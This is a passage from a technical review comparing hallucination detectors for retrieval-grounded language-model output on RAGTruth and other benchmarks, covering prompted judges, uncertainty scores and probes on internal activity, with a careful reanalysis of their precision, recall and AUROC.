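On TRIVIA+ the judge has the highest F1, and the fine-tuned model scores slightly below SelfCheckGPT with Claude's samples. The gaps are small. A test on all 3,224 responses would leave a margin of error of about two points either side of each F1, and the real margins are wider because some of those responses were used to train the fine-tuned model. The judge's lead may be slightly understated, because it has no threshold to adjust, while Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and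 the fine-tuned model to maximise F1 on the test data.

The false-alarm rates changed far more than F1 did. The fine-tuned model's rate rose from 8% to 30%, but its precision only partly reflects this because hallucinations are twice as common on TRIVIA+ as on RAGTruth. At RAGTruth's prevalence, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 36% instead of 58%. One likely cause of the rise is longer sources, which average 9,300 characters on TRIVIA+ and 1,300 on RAGTruth's answers. Chen and colleagues had to drop the longest 16% of the training examples, so the model was not trained on sources as long as some of those in the test.

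SelfCheckGPT with Claude's samples moved the other way, from 73% false alarms to 23%. The type of question may explain this. RAGTruth's answers average over 100 words, and two faithful answers to "how to prepare for an ultrasound" can include different advice. Many TRIVIA+ questions ask for a single fact, so faithful answers should agree more often. The sampling model matters too, since replacing GPT-4-mini with Claude raised precision on TRIVIA+ by 14 points. If the unnamed commercial generator was Claude, which its description doesn't rule out, about a third of the responses would have been compared with samples from the model that wrote them.

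SelfCheckGPT with Claude's samples also has the highest AUROC on TRIVIA+, at 0.795, against 0.766 for the judge and 0.777 for the fine-tuned model. This comparison is unfair to the judge because its yes-or-no verdicts give only one point on the ROC curve. The judge's AUROC is therefore the average of its recall and the share of clean responses it does not flag. The same average for SelfCheckGPT at its chosen threshold is about 0.75, slightly below the judge's.

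HaluEval, the third benchmark, is easy enough to give misleading scores. Its hallucinated answers come from GPT-3.5, which was told to write wrong answers. The fine-tuned model had 99.9% precision and 99.3% recall on this benchmark, for an F1 of 99.6%, compared with 67.1% on RAGTruth's answers and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues found that the deliberately wrong answers form a visibly separate cluster when a language model converts the responses to vectors, so the detector may only need to recognise a style of writing. SelfCheckGPT, which cannot learn such a style, had an F1 of 87% on HaluEval.

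The fourth benchmark, Dolly, was too small for fine-tuning. SelfCheckGPT with Claude's samples had 56.7% precision and 81.0% recall, while the judge had 64.6% precision and 65.5% recall. Their F1 scores, 66.7% and 65.1%, are only about five points above what flagging everything would give.

### What SelfCheckGPT's recall of 94% means

A recall of 93.8% on RAGTruth's answers looks excellent next to the fine-tuned model's 70%. But Chen and colleagues also report that the method classified only 35.8% of answers correctly. With recall R, precision P and prevalence p, the share of correct classifications is

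1 − p(1 − R) − pR(1/P − 1)

The first subtraction removes the missed hallucinations and the second removes the false alarms. Setting the result equal to 0.358, with P = 0.209 and R = 0.938, gives a prevalence of 17.8%, which matches the 160 hallucinated answers among the 900 in RAGTruth's test set. SelfCheckGPT therefore flagged about four in five answers, including about 150 of the 160 hallucinated ones and about 570 of the 740 clean ones.

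Flagging all 900 would have given an F1 of 30%, so the method gained four points. Its AUROC is 0.584, not far above guessing.

The high recall comes mostly from how the researchers chose the threshold. As with tokens, the threshold that maximizes F1 flags every answer whose chance of being hallucinated is more than half the maximum F1. Here that cutoff is 17.1%, slightly less than the prevalence, so the threshold flags even answers of average estimated risk and leaves out only those that look unusually safe. Any score that barely separates hallucinated from clean answers will have high recall and low precision when tuned this way.

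The flags are nearly worthless, but the absence of a flag is somewhat informative. About 180 answers, a fifth of the total, were not flagged. Roughly 10 of these were hallucinated, which is 5% or 6%, compared with 18% of all answers. A user could treat the unflagged answers as lower-risk, although the threshold might not work as well on new data.

This was also an unfavourable test of SelfCheckGPT, which relies on samples from the model that wrote the response. The entailment model did the comparing here, so GPT-4-mini or Claude must have written the samples, and neither wrote RAGTruth's answers. Disagreement between the samples and a response therefore showed that two models had answered differently, which can happen when both are faithful. The small number of samples probably mattered less, because performance had fallen little with fewer samples in the developers' own tests.

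Niu and colleagues had tested SelfCheckGPT on the same corpus. They took three samples from the model that wrote each response and used GPT-3.5 instead of an entailment model to compare them. On answers, precision was 35.0% and recall 58.0%, for an F1 of 43.7%. The false-alarm rate works out at about 23%, less than a third of the rate in the Amazon test. The tests differ in both the source of the samples and the model that compares them, so the results don't show which difference helped. The entailment version's tendency to penalise omitted details may explain some of the extra false alarms in the Amazon test.

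Even with the generator's own samples, SelfCheckGPT did poorly on RAGTruth's other tasks. On summaries, it had 31.1% precision, 56.5% recall and an F1 of 40.1%, three points above flagging every response. On business descriptions, its F1 was 74.8%, below the 78.3% from flagging every response. It probably missed some errors there because the generator is likely to misread empty fields the same way in every sample.

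### Prompted judges on whole responses

Early tests gave prompted judges a reputation for flagging too much. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to list unsupported spans and told it how they treat empty fields, but it still flagged every business description. On answers, its precision was 33.2% and its recall was 90.6%. On summaries, they were 31.5% and 97.6%. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 39% of clean answers and 62% of clean summaries.

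Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge in the Amazon study, raised about half as many false alarms on answers, but its recall was five points lower. Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to better models and a carefully written prompt. The improvement has continued. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini, given no examples, with detectors that the researchers fine-tuned on RAGTruth. They chose thresholds on the training data, not the test data.

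| Response-level F1 on RAGTruth (%) | Answers | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 30 | 78 | 37 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 48.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 43.9 | 75.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 60.0 | 86.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 91.0 | 71.6 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 48.9 | 82.6 | 27.5 |

(Niu and colleagues print GPT-4-turbo's F1 on answers as 45.6%, but their precision and recall give 48.6%.)

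The two Qwen3-4B rows show most clearly what labels add, because both use the same small model on the same text. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 by 27 points on answers and 30 on summaries. GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger model to begin with, closes more than half of the gap on answers while using RAGTruth's labels only to set a threshold.

However, fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good detector. LettuceDetect-large, which uses ModernBERT-large as its encoder, has a response-level F1 of about 60% on summaries. Parchiev and colleagues used the same encoder but trained only small added layers, and got 27.5%, which is lower than the F1 from flagging every response.

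Some prompted methods have higher precision than recall. Kovács and Recski list results for three evaluation tools that use language models as judges. Across all tasks at the response level, TruLens had 46.5% precision and 85.8% recall, but RAGAS had 62.0% precision and 44.8% recall, and ChainPoll had 54.8% precision and 40.6% recall. GPT-4-turbo caught every hallucinated business description by flagging all the descriptions, whereas ChainPoll missed almost two thirds of the hallucinated ones. The balance between precision and recall depends on the model, the instructions and the rule that turns the model's output into a verdict.

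### Prompted judges on spans

The judges lose more precision at the span level because there is much more clean text to flag by mistake. The last column below estimates how much of the clean text each detector flagged, using the pooled prevalence of about 4%.

| Span level, all RAGTruth tasks (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 | about 18 |
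| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 | about 11 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 | about 2 |
| LettuceDetect-large, fine-tuned | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 | about 1 |

GPT-4-turbo found 7 to 11 percentage points more of the hallucinated text than the trained detectors, but flagged six to nine times as much clean text. The gain in recall was largest on summaries, where trained detectors are weakest. GPT-4-turbo caught 65.4% of the hallucinated characters in summaries with 14.7% precision, while LettuceDetect-large caught 35.5% with 60.2% precision. On answers, GPT-4-turbo had lower recall than LettuceDetect-large, 52.0% against 62.1%.

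Some of the lost precision comes from span boundaries. Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini, with reasoning, on all the datasets in SHAM-Bench. Its marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 labelled spans, or 75%. Marks that were longer than the annotators' exceeded them by 23 words on average. If a judge marks 28 words to cover a five-word error, its precision on that mark is only 18%, even though it found the right place. A judge with a general instruction lacks the thousands of training examples that show a trained detector where RAGTruth's annotators start and end their spans.

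Newer judges still mark text in clean responses, so long marks don't explain all of the lost precision. GPT-5-mini's average span F1 is 60.3% on RAGTruth's answers and 54.1% on its summaries. A detector that marks nothing would get about 82% and 77%, the shares of clean responses. GPT-5-mini must therefore have marked something in at least a quarter of the clean answers and 30% of the clean summaries, even if it scored zero on every hallucinated response. It presumably scored above zero on some of those, so the true shares are higher.

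### Uncertainty scores on words and names

Two studies have tested training-free scores on units smaller than a whole response. In both, the models answered without a source text, so the results are only indirect evidence about grounded text.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested five uncertainty scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a name, a date or a function word, and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated. They ran the biographies through Llama 3 8B to get the probabilities for the scores. Two of the scores were token probability and entropy, and the other three were designed to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording.

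Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) looks at the ten most likely alternatives for each token and uses an entailment model to sort them. If S is the total probability of the alternatives that preserve the meaning and C is the total for those that contradict it, then

CCP = −log(S / (S + C))

Suppose the model wrote "began" with probability 0.40, and the alternatives were "started" at 0.35 and "ended" at 0.05. The ordinary score, −log 0.40, is 0.92, which looks suspicious. CCP is only −log(0.75/0.80), or 0.06, because "began" and "started" mean the same thing and together hold 0.75 of the 0.80 probability on these three words.

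SAR multiplies each token's −log p by how much removing the token changes the sentence's meaning. Focus scores only keywords, mainly nouns and names, and adds to each score part of the uncertainty of earlier words that the model attended to.

| Single units in biographies (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 18 | 74 | 29 | about 59 |
| Entropy | 17 | 86 | 28 | about 74 |
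| CCP | 15 | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| SAR | 26 | 51 | 34 | about 26 |
| Focus | 38 | 66 | 48 | about 19 |
| Flagging everything | 15 | 100 | 26 | 100 |

Yeh and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data, which had the same effect as for SelfCheckGPT. CCP's recall of 100% means that it got its best F1 by flagging every word. Token probability and entropy did barely better.

Focus is clearly the best of the five, but much of its advantage seems to come from skipping function words. This avoids many false alarms, because only 12% of words like "in" and "on" in the biographies are hallucinated, compared with about a third of nouns. Focus still flagged many names, including correct ones such as the film "A Bronx Tale". Using larger models typically improved AUROC by less than 0.01.

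The second study covers short answers in 14 languages. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, had GPT-4o write questions from Wikipedia passages and asked 24 models to answer without the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and marked the errors. The result is a dataset called PsiloQA. These are the English scores, at the character level:

| Detector | Average precision (%) | IoU (%) |
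|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 59.4 | 45.7 |
| CCP | 62.5 | 45.7 |
| Focus | 63.6 | 45.7 |
| LettuceDetect-base (trained on RAGTruth) | 54.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with three examples | 63.2 | 40.0 |
| ModernBERT-base, fine-tuned on PsiloQA | 81.6 | 68.2 |

Here uncertainty scores beat a trained detector, but that detector was trained on a different kind of text. A similar encoder trained on PsiloQA's training data scored 27 points higher in average precision than LettuceDetect-base and 18 points higher than Focus.

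Token probability, CCP and Focus all have the same IoU, 45.69%, and they also tie in Czech, Finnish and Hindi. Three different methods are unlikely to agree to two decimal places unless their thresholds led to the same marks. Rykov and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data and probably found that flagging every character gave the best IoU. The 45.69% would then be the average share of hallucinated characters in an answer, and LettuceDetect-base and the prompted Qwen model would both have done worse than flagging everything.

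A given average precision is also easier to reach on PsiloQA than on RAGTruth. In Parchiev and colleagues' test on PsiloQA's English answers, a prompted model that marked nothing had an average precision of 51.3%, which is what guessing would give. Focus scored about 12 points above that, and LettuceDetect-base about three.

### What is missing for grounded text

A fair test of uncertainty scores on grounded text requires the detector to have access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the responses. Parchiev and colleagues ran such a test at the response level. Qwen3-4B answered questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset and also supplied the uncertainty scores. The best single score, average token entropy, had an AUROC of 0.674, and a combination of the best scores reached 0.690. GPT-5.4-mini as a judge reached 0.846, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reached 0.870.

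The three uncertainty scores range in AUROC from 0.588 to 0.674, but their F1 scores all lie between 39% and 40%. This would happen if each threshold were so low that the detector flagged nearly every response. Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of their RAGTruth test, arguing that a second model's uncertainty is a poor guide to the original generator's.

Span-level tests on grounded text are even rarer. In SHAM-Bench, the broadest span-level comparison, Huang and Lane did not test methods that need hidden states or repeated samples. In 2025, Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no such test for detectors based purely on internal activity, and they suggested using RAGTruth's span labels for one.

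*CORTEX* has since filled part of the gap with a token-level test on RAGTruth's answers, in which three open models each read the source and the answer. Token probability did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.47 for all three models. LLM-Check, which was designed to work without training and uses patterns in attention and hidden states, reached 0.61 to 0.65. Most of the probes, which learn from labels, reached 0.88 to 0.94.

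An AUROC below 0.5 means that hallucinated tokens were, if anything, more predictable than clean ones. The position of the errors may explain this. Niu and colleagues found that hallucinations in RAGTruth's answers tend to come near the end, and Yeh and colleagues found that models become more confident as a sentence goes on, even as errors become more common. Most errors in these answers also add information missing from the source rather than contradict it, and ordinary advice is easy to predict whether or not the source contains it.

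LLM-Check's average precision was between 7% and 10%, compared with about 5% for guessing. On the same answers, LettuceDetect-large has a character-level precision of 67% and a recall of 62%. These measures differ from average precision, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

The *CORTEX* test covers one of RAGTruth's three tasks and gives no precision or recall at a fixed threshold. It also uses a second model's probabilities, the weakness that led Parchiev and colleagues to leave such scores out. None of these comparisons tests SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, ReDeEP or LUMINA on human-marked spans in grounded text. Researchers could do much of this testing now, because four of RAGTruth's six generators are open models. They could rerun those models on the original prompts, collect each model's own probabilities, hidden states and samples, and score the results against the existing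 marks for two thirds of the corpus.

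## Detectors trained on internal activity: is the advantage in the labels or in what is read?

Trained detectors have scored far higher than training-free ones on span-labelled tests, but the two kinds differ both in whether they use labels and in what they read. Probes help separate the two effects because they are trained on labels but read a model's internal activity. Results so far suggest that labels matter more, although few experiments vary only one factor.

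### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model hallucinates when it attends too little to the source and too much to its own text. For each attention head and each new token, they compute

Lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

A_source is a head's average attention weight per token of the prompt, which contains the source. A_new is its average per token of the response so far. If a head puts 60% of its attention on a 600-token prompt and 40% on 50 tokens of new text, the averages are 0.001 and 0.008, and the ratio A_source / (A_source + A_new) is 0.11. With the same split after 200 new tokens, the ratio is 0.33, so it also depends on the token's position in the response.

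Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a stretch of text and feed the averages to a logistic regression, which learns one weight per head. GPT-4o supplied the labels by marking errors in about 3,700 summaries and answers, and these labels matched human judgement on 97% of a 70-example sample.

The learned weights show why labels help. For many heads, more attention to the source goes with fewer hallucinations, but for others it goes with more. A label-free rule that always treats more attention to the source as better would score those other heads in the wrong direction. A classifier trained on answers and tested on summaries had an AUROC of 82.8% when it used the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign, compared with 75.4% for the 100 with the most positive weights and 74.4% for the 100 with the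 most negative.

Changing what the classifier read made less difference. In the same test, a classifier reading all 1,024 ratios scored 85.3%, and one reading hidden states from layer 28 scored 83.6%. When trained on summaries and tested on answers, the hidden-state classifier did better, with 84.7% against 82.0%. A small text-reading entailment model trained on the same labels did much worse (55.1% and 71.0%), though a few thousand examples may be too few to fine-tune such a model well.

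These AUROCs are the only detection scores Chuang and colleagues report. They come from an easy version of the task, in which the text was already divided into stretches that were either wholly hallucinated or wholly clean. When the classifier had to judge fixed eight-token chunks on a new task, AUROC fell to about 66%.

### The same labels with different evidence

*Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) compares an attention-based detector with a text-reading one on the same RAGTruth labels and reports precision and recall. Llama 3 8B, which wrote none of the responses, reads each one with its source. For each attention head, the detector takes three numbers per token: the average attention the token receives from the rest of the response, how evenly that attention is spread, and how widely the token itself attends. A small Transformer processes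 the resulting 3,072 numbers for every token, and a final layer, a conditional random field, picks the most probable sequence of labels, which discourages isolated flags.

One version uses raw attention weights. The other multiplies each weight by the size of the vector that the attended token passes on, because common words can receive a lot of attention but contribute little. The text-reading baseline is Llama 3 8B itself, fine-tuned to output the positions of hallucinated spans. Each cell gives F1, with precision / recall in brackets.

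| Token level (%) | Answers | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention features, raw | 56.3 (47.7 / 68.7) | 55.3 (55.6 / 55.0) | 42.7 (51.1 / 36.7) |
| Attention features, adjusted | 55.6 (57.4 / 54.0) | 55.2 (53.4 / 57.1) | 44.5 (51.0 / 39.5) |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 59.7 (62.8 / 56.9) | 50.4 (55.4 / 46.2) | 41.6 (52.0 / 34.6) |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 20.5 (54.3 / 12.6) | 0.6 (29.6 / 0.3) | 0 (0 / 0) |

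The better version of the attention detector scores 4.9 F1 points higher than the fine-tuned model on business descriptions and 2.9 higher on summaries, but 3.4 lower on answers. Both gains come mainly from higher recall. On business descriptions, the attention detector found 65% of the tokens in evident conflicts with the record, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned model, while the two performed about equally on evident baseless information.

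This is weak evidence that attention contains something the text does not. When Ogasa and Arase repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, the gains shrank to 0.5 and 1.1 points and the loss on answers grew to 8 points. The baseline also had to output character positions as numbers, which language models tend to do badly. LettuceDetect-large, which reads only text and was trained on the same corpus, scores at least as high on all three tasks, though the comparison is rough because its scores count characters rather than tokens.

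Lookback Lens scores close to zero here because it flags almost nothing, which Ogasa and Arase attribute to the rarity of hallucinated tokens. Logistic regression trained on such data seldom outputs a probability above 0.5, even if it ranks tokens fairly well. *RAGognizer* reports a token-level AUROC of 85.4% for Lookback Lens on RAGTruth's answers, so the threshold may cause much of the problem.

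The choice of classifier also affects performance. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for lookback ratios with logistic regression, which judges each position separately. The same ratios reached 0.838 with a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence in both directions. Instead of attention, the paper's own detector uses word overlap with the source, an entailment model's scores and a small language model's token probabilities. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with logistic regression to 0.84 with the recurrent network. The recurrent network therefore added about 0.11 in each case, while switching between attention and outside signals changed almost nothing. The attention tests covered only responses from RAGTruth's four open generators, so the comparison between the two kinds of signal is approximate.

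*CORTEX* is the cleanest test of how a probe's input affects detection. On RAGTruth's answers, it trains the same small neural network on the same human labels and changes only the input. The ranges cover three models that read the text.

| What the classifier reads | Average precision (%) | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Relative contributions of attention and feed-forward layers (ICR Probe) | 25–27 | not reported |
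| Hidden states (SAPLMA) | 39–42 | 49–51 |
| Selected features extracted from hidden states (RAGLens) | 42–46 | 51–53 |
| Change in hidden states when the source is removed (CORTEX) | 49–53 | 55–59 |

The evidence a detector reads clearly matters in this test. CORTEX runs the model over the answer twice, with and without the source, and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. It also subtracts the change already present in the earlier answer tokens that each token attends to, so that a word continuing a grounded statement does not look ungrounded. The method adds about ten points over plain hidden states, but smoothing the scores of the plain hidden-state probe adds nearly as much without any new evidence.

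*Grounding Probes* compares detection from hidden states with detection from text, scoring whole responses on RAGTruth's full test set. Its probe averages a separate model's middle-layer hidden states over the response and applies logistic regression. When that model had 14 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, against 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large. At a threshold of 0.5, however, LettuceDetect had the higher F1, at 79.2% against 76.3% for the probe. The paper doesn't report precision or recall.

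The probe's advantage was largest on summaries, where its AUROC was 0.838 and LettuceDetect's was 0.746. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the overall AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 82.0%, so they must make partly different mistakes. But the probe's reader is about 35 times the size of LettuceDetect, and some of the probe's advantage may come from a larger model understanding the text better. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter reader still reached an AUROC of 0.879.

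### The same evidence with and without labels

The opposite experiment keeps the internals fixed and removes the labels. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, developed a way to train a classifier on a model's hidden states without hallucination labels:

1. Collect many unlabelled answers, and take the hidden state of each answer's last token.
2. Subtract the average hidden state, and find the k directions v_1 to v_k along which the answers vary most, with σ_j as the strength of direction j.
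3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average in those directions: ζ = (1/k) Σ σ_j (f · v_j)², where f is its centred hidden state.
4. Treat answers with scores above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as truthful, and train a small neural network on these guessed labels.

The method assumes that hallucinations are a minority and lie unusually far from the centre. Du and colleagues still needed 100 labelled examples to choose the layer, the threshold and k.

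On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope had a response-level AUROC of 78.6% with Llama 2 7B. A classifier trained on the same hidden states with real labels reached 81.0%. Real labels added only 2.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance with about 200 test questions. The labels recorded whether an answer resembled a reference answer, so this test did not measure faithfulness to a supplied source.

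*Grounding Probes* provides two comparisons on grounded text. In one, its developers asked each reader model whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the model's probability of answering yes as the score. This score's AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 across the four models, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same models. Both methods used the same source, response and reader, so the probe's advantage came from labels, from reading hidden states instead of an answer, or from both. The developers tried only one prompt, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

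In the other comparison, the developers trained probes on 100,000 to 429,000 labels that recorded whether answers written without a source matched a reference. These probes reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on its 15,090 human-labelled responses. Some other settings also differed, but after the developers allowed for the largest of these differences, the gap was still 0.08 to 0.21. A good detector based on hidden states therefore also needs training labels that define the same kind of error it is supposed to find.

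In one comparison, however, the training-free detector LUMINA scored higher than the labelled probe. *Grounding Probes* cites a published response-level AUROC of 0.857 for LUMINA on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, while the labelled probe averaged 0.818 on RAGTruth responses from those two generators. Fewer than 100 of the 900 responses were hallucinated, so the estimates are imprecise, but training on labels does not guarantee a higher score than a training-free detector that uses a well-chosen signal.

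### Classifiers built on ReDeEP-style scores

ReDeEP scores a model's use of the source and its use of stored knowledge, then takes a weighted difference of the two scores. In *InterpDetect*, Tan and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the scores from all 448 attention heads and 28 feed-forward layers of Qwen3-0.6B. They did not report a comparison with ReDeEP's formula on the same scores, which would have directly measured the value of labels.

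They used questions about company financial reports and labelled errors in the answers automatically with LettuceDetect. They kept an answer if at least one of two language-model judges agreed with LettuceDetect's overall verdict on it. The classifier therefore learned to use internal activity to reproduce judgements that came largely from a detector that reads text. At the sentence level, the best classifier had validation precision of 79.0%, recall of 74.3% and F1 of 76.6%.

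At the response level, one flagged sentence was enough to flag the whole answer:

| Response level: precision / recall, F1 (%) | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's scores | 63.9 / 89.8, 74.7 | 62.9 / 94.0, 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 70.3 / 20.3, 31.5 | 78.8 / 31.3, 44.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 77.3 / 93.0, 84.4 | 91.7 / 66.3, 76.9 |

Qwen3-0.6B detects hallucinations poorly when prompted, so training a classifier on its internal activity helped a great deal, mostly by raising recall. The high recall is less impressive given the number of false alarms. For Qwen's own answers, the reported percentages imply that the classifier caught 115 of 128 hallucinated responses and raised 65 false alarms. Tan and colleagues do not give the number of clean responses, but if it was 72, flagging every response would have had the same precision.

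### RAGognizer: letting the labels change the internals

The probes above leave the language model unchanged. RAGognizer also trains the model, so that its hidden states become easier to classify.

Its developers first built a dataset called RAGognize. They collected Wikipedia facts whose references date from after 23 May 2024, so that the four models tested could not have learned them in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the facts into questions. Half of the prompts included the passage with the answer among similar but irrelevant ones, and the other half contained only irrelevant passages. Two Llama and two Mistral models wrote 18,492 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens. One person checked 100 of the responses, and Gemini's response-level verdicts had an F1 of 95.4% against that person's.

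The detector is a small neural network attached to the middle layer of Qwen3-4B. It gives each token a probability of being hallucinated. Training minimises

L = L_language + λ L_detection

L_language is the usual next-token loss and L_detection is the cross-entropy loss on the hallucination labels, with λ set to 1. Both losses update the detector and a set of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model. Training on the labels therefore changes the hidden states that the detector reads.

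In Llama 2 7B, joint training raised the AUROC for separating hallucinated from clean tokens at the middle layer from 78.9% with the original model to 89.6%. It also reduced the share of hallucinated responses from 57.0% to 13.3%. For Qwen3-4B, which already made few errors, the share fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

Detection improved slightly further when the developers removed the model's ability to generate text. With Qwen3-4B, AUROC on RAGognize rose from 92.7% to 93.1% without the part of the model that predicts words, and to 93.7% with the detector moved to the last layer. The resulting system is built much like LettuceDetect, which is also a classifier on the hidden states of a network fine-tuned on labelled data. The difference between detectors that read text and those that read internal activity therefore depends partly on how much of the network can be trained on the labels.

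*RAGognizer* compares seven detectors at the token level on question answering. An asterisk marks a dataset that also supplied training or calibration data for the detector. HDM-2-3B is a fine-tuned language model that reads text, and its developers also made HDM-Bench. HallucinationProbes is a probe with adapters, trained to find factual errors in text written without a source.

| Token-level AUROC (%) | Hallucination labels | Reads | RAGTruth answers | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
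|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | yes | text | 95.6* | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| HDM-2-3B | yes | text | 90.6* | 68.7 | 75.0* |
| Lookback Lens | yes | attention | 85.4* | 77.8* | – |
| HallucinationProbes | yes | hidden states | 70.1 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| RAGognizer | yes | hidden states | 90.3 | 93.3* | 77.0 |
| HaloScope | no | hidden states | 55.9* | 48.4* | – |
| Perplexity | no | token probabilities | 64.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

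The paper reports only AUROC for detection, not precision or recall. RAGognizer has the highest average AUROC over the three datasets, 86.9%, but that includes its home dataset. On the other two it averages 83.6%, just ahead of HDM-2-3B at 82.8% and LettuceDetect at 82.3%.

Comparing HaloScope with RAGognizer comes closest to isolating the effect of labels, because both read hidden states from Qwen3-4B. On RAGognize, RAGognizer leads by 45 points. Much of that gap has other causes, since Du and colleagues designed HaloScope for whole responses, and the main directions of variation among single tokens may reflect word type, for example, rather than errors. The comparison is fairer on whole responses, where HaloScope scores 71.4% and RAGognizer 94.9%. Even this 23.5-point gap overstates the effect of labels, because RAGognizer's joint training also changed the hidden states.

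When detectors are trained on the same labels, what they read appears to make a difference of 10 to 16 points. LettuceDetect beats Lookback Lens by 10 points on RAGTruth, where both learned from its labels, and RAGognizer beats Lookback Lens by 16 on RAGognize. But Lookback Lens uses logistic regression while the other two train a network, and the earlier test of lookback ratios found that a better classifier alone could add 11 points.

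RAGognizer beats LettuceDetect by 32 points on RAGognize, but only RAGognizer had trained on that dataset, so the lead could come from the labels rather than from reading hidden states. On RAGTruth, which only LettuceDetect had trained on, LettuceDetect leads by 5 points. Training LettuceDetect on RAGognize would show whether reading a language model's hidden states has any advantage over reading the text with an encoder when both detectors have the same labels. Training a plain probe on the unmodified Qwen3-4B would show how much the adapters contribute.

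Small gaps between papers mean little here, because differences in implementation can evidently change a score by as much as some of the effects in question. *RAGognizer* reports a response-level AUROC of 91.9% for LettuceDetect-large on RAGTruth's answers, while *Grounding Probes* reports 85.5%. In *CORTEX*, token probability is slightly worse than guessing on these answers, yet perplexity, which is computed from the same probabilities, reaches 64.6% in the table above.

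Still, in token-level results on RAGTruth's answers, detectors trained on RAGTruth labels mostly score between 85% and 96%, whether they read text, attention or hidden states. Detectors that use no hallucination labels score between 47% and 65%. ICR Probe scored only 51% to 54% despite being trained on labels, which shows that labels are not enough when the signal is uninformative. When the signal is reasonably informative, labels seem to account for most of the advantage.

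### A probe belongs to one model

A probe's weights apply to specific numbers inside one model. Position 500 in one model's hidden state has no fixed counterpart in another's, and even related models may differ in size. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 attention heads, so a classifier trained on the 7B model's 1,024 ratios, one per head, does not fit it. Chuang and colleagues used linear regression to estimate the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. On marked spans in answers, the 7B classifier had an AUROC of 80.6% with these estimates, against 93.3% for a classifier trained on the 13B model. *LEMON* (2026) aims for attention-based monitoring that works on new models without retraining.

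Probes need activations, so users of closed generators have to pass the finished text through an open model, as Ogasa and Arase did. The generator can then change without invalidating the probe, but the probe still depends on the model that reads the text. Each probe in *Grounding Probes* is specific to one reader model, one layer and one numerical precision. Accidentally loading the reader at a different precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Switching to a new reader means extracting its hidden states for all the labelled responses and refitting the probe, which takes under an hour on one data-centre GPU.

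RAGognizer can score each token as its own model writes it, and its detector adds only 3.7 million parameters. For this live monitoring, an operator has to use the modified model as the generator, and switching to another model requires repeating the fine-tuning.

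## What happens when the task, the dataset or the generating model changes

Most published scores for trained detectors come from the same dataset as their training labels, and ReDeEP's best-known scores come from a dataset its developers tuned it on. Precision and recall could be very different on software patches or the output of a newer model.

### Trained detectors on unfamiliar datasets

SHAM-Bench is the broadest test of how detectors handle these changes. Huang and Lane combined 6,461 responses from six human-labelled datasets, covering six tasks, and ran seven detectors on them. About 41% of the responses come from RAGTruth. Others are summaries by ten language models, from FaithBench, and short summaries and translations by systems that mostly predate large language models. The remaining three datasets are FAVABench, Mu-SHROOM and the ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled.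 Models wrote those texts without a source, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve passages for the detectors to use as sources. If the passages lack the evidence that the original annotators used, even a good detector will make mistakes.

The table gives average span-level precision / recall. LettuceDetect-large, an encoder, and the Llama 2 13B detector were trained on RAGTruth. The PsiloQA model, also an encoder, was trained on PsiloQA's automatic labels. GPT-5-mini is a prompted judge that generates reasoning before its answer.

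| Responses | Hallucinated words (%) | LettuceDetect-large | Llama 2 13B | PsiloQA model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
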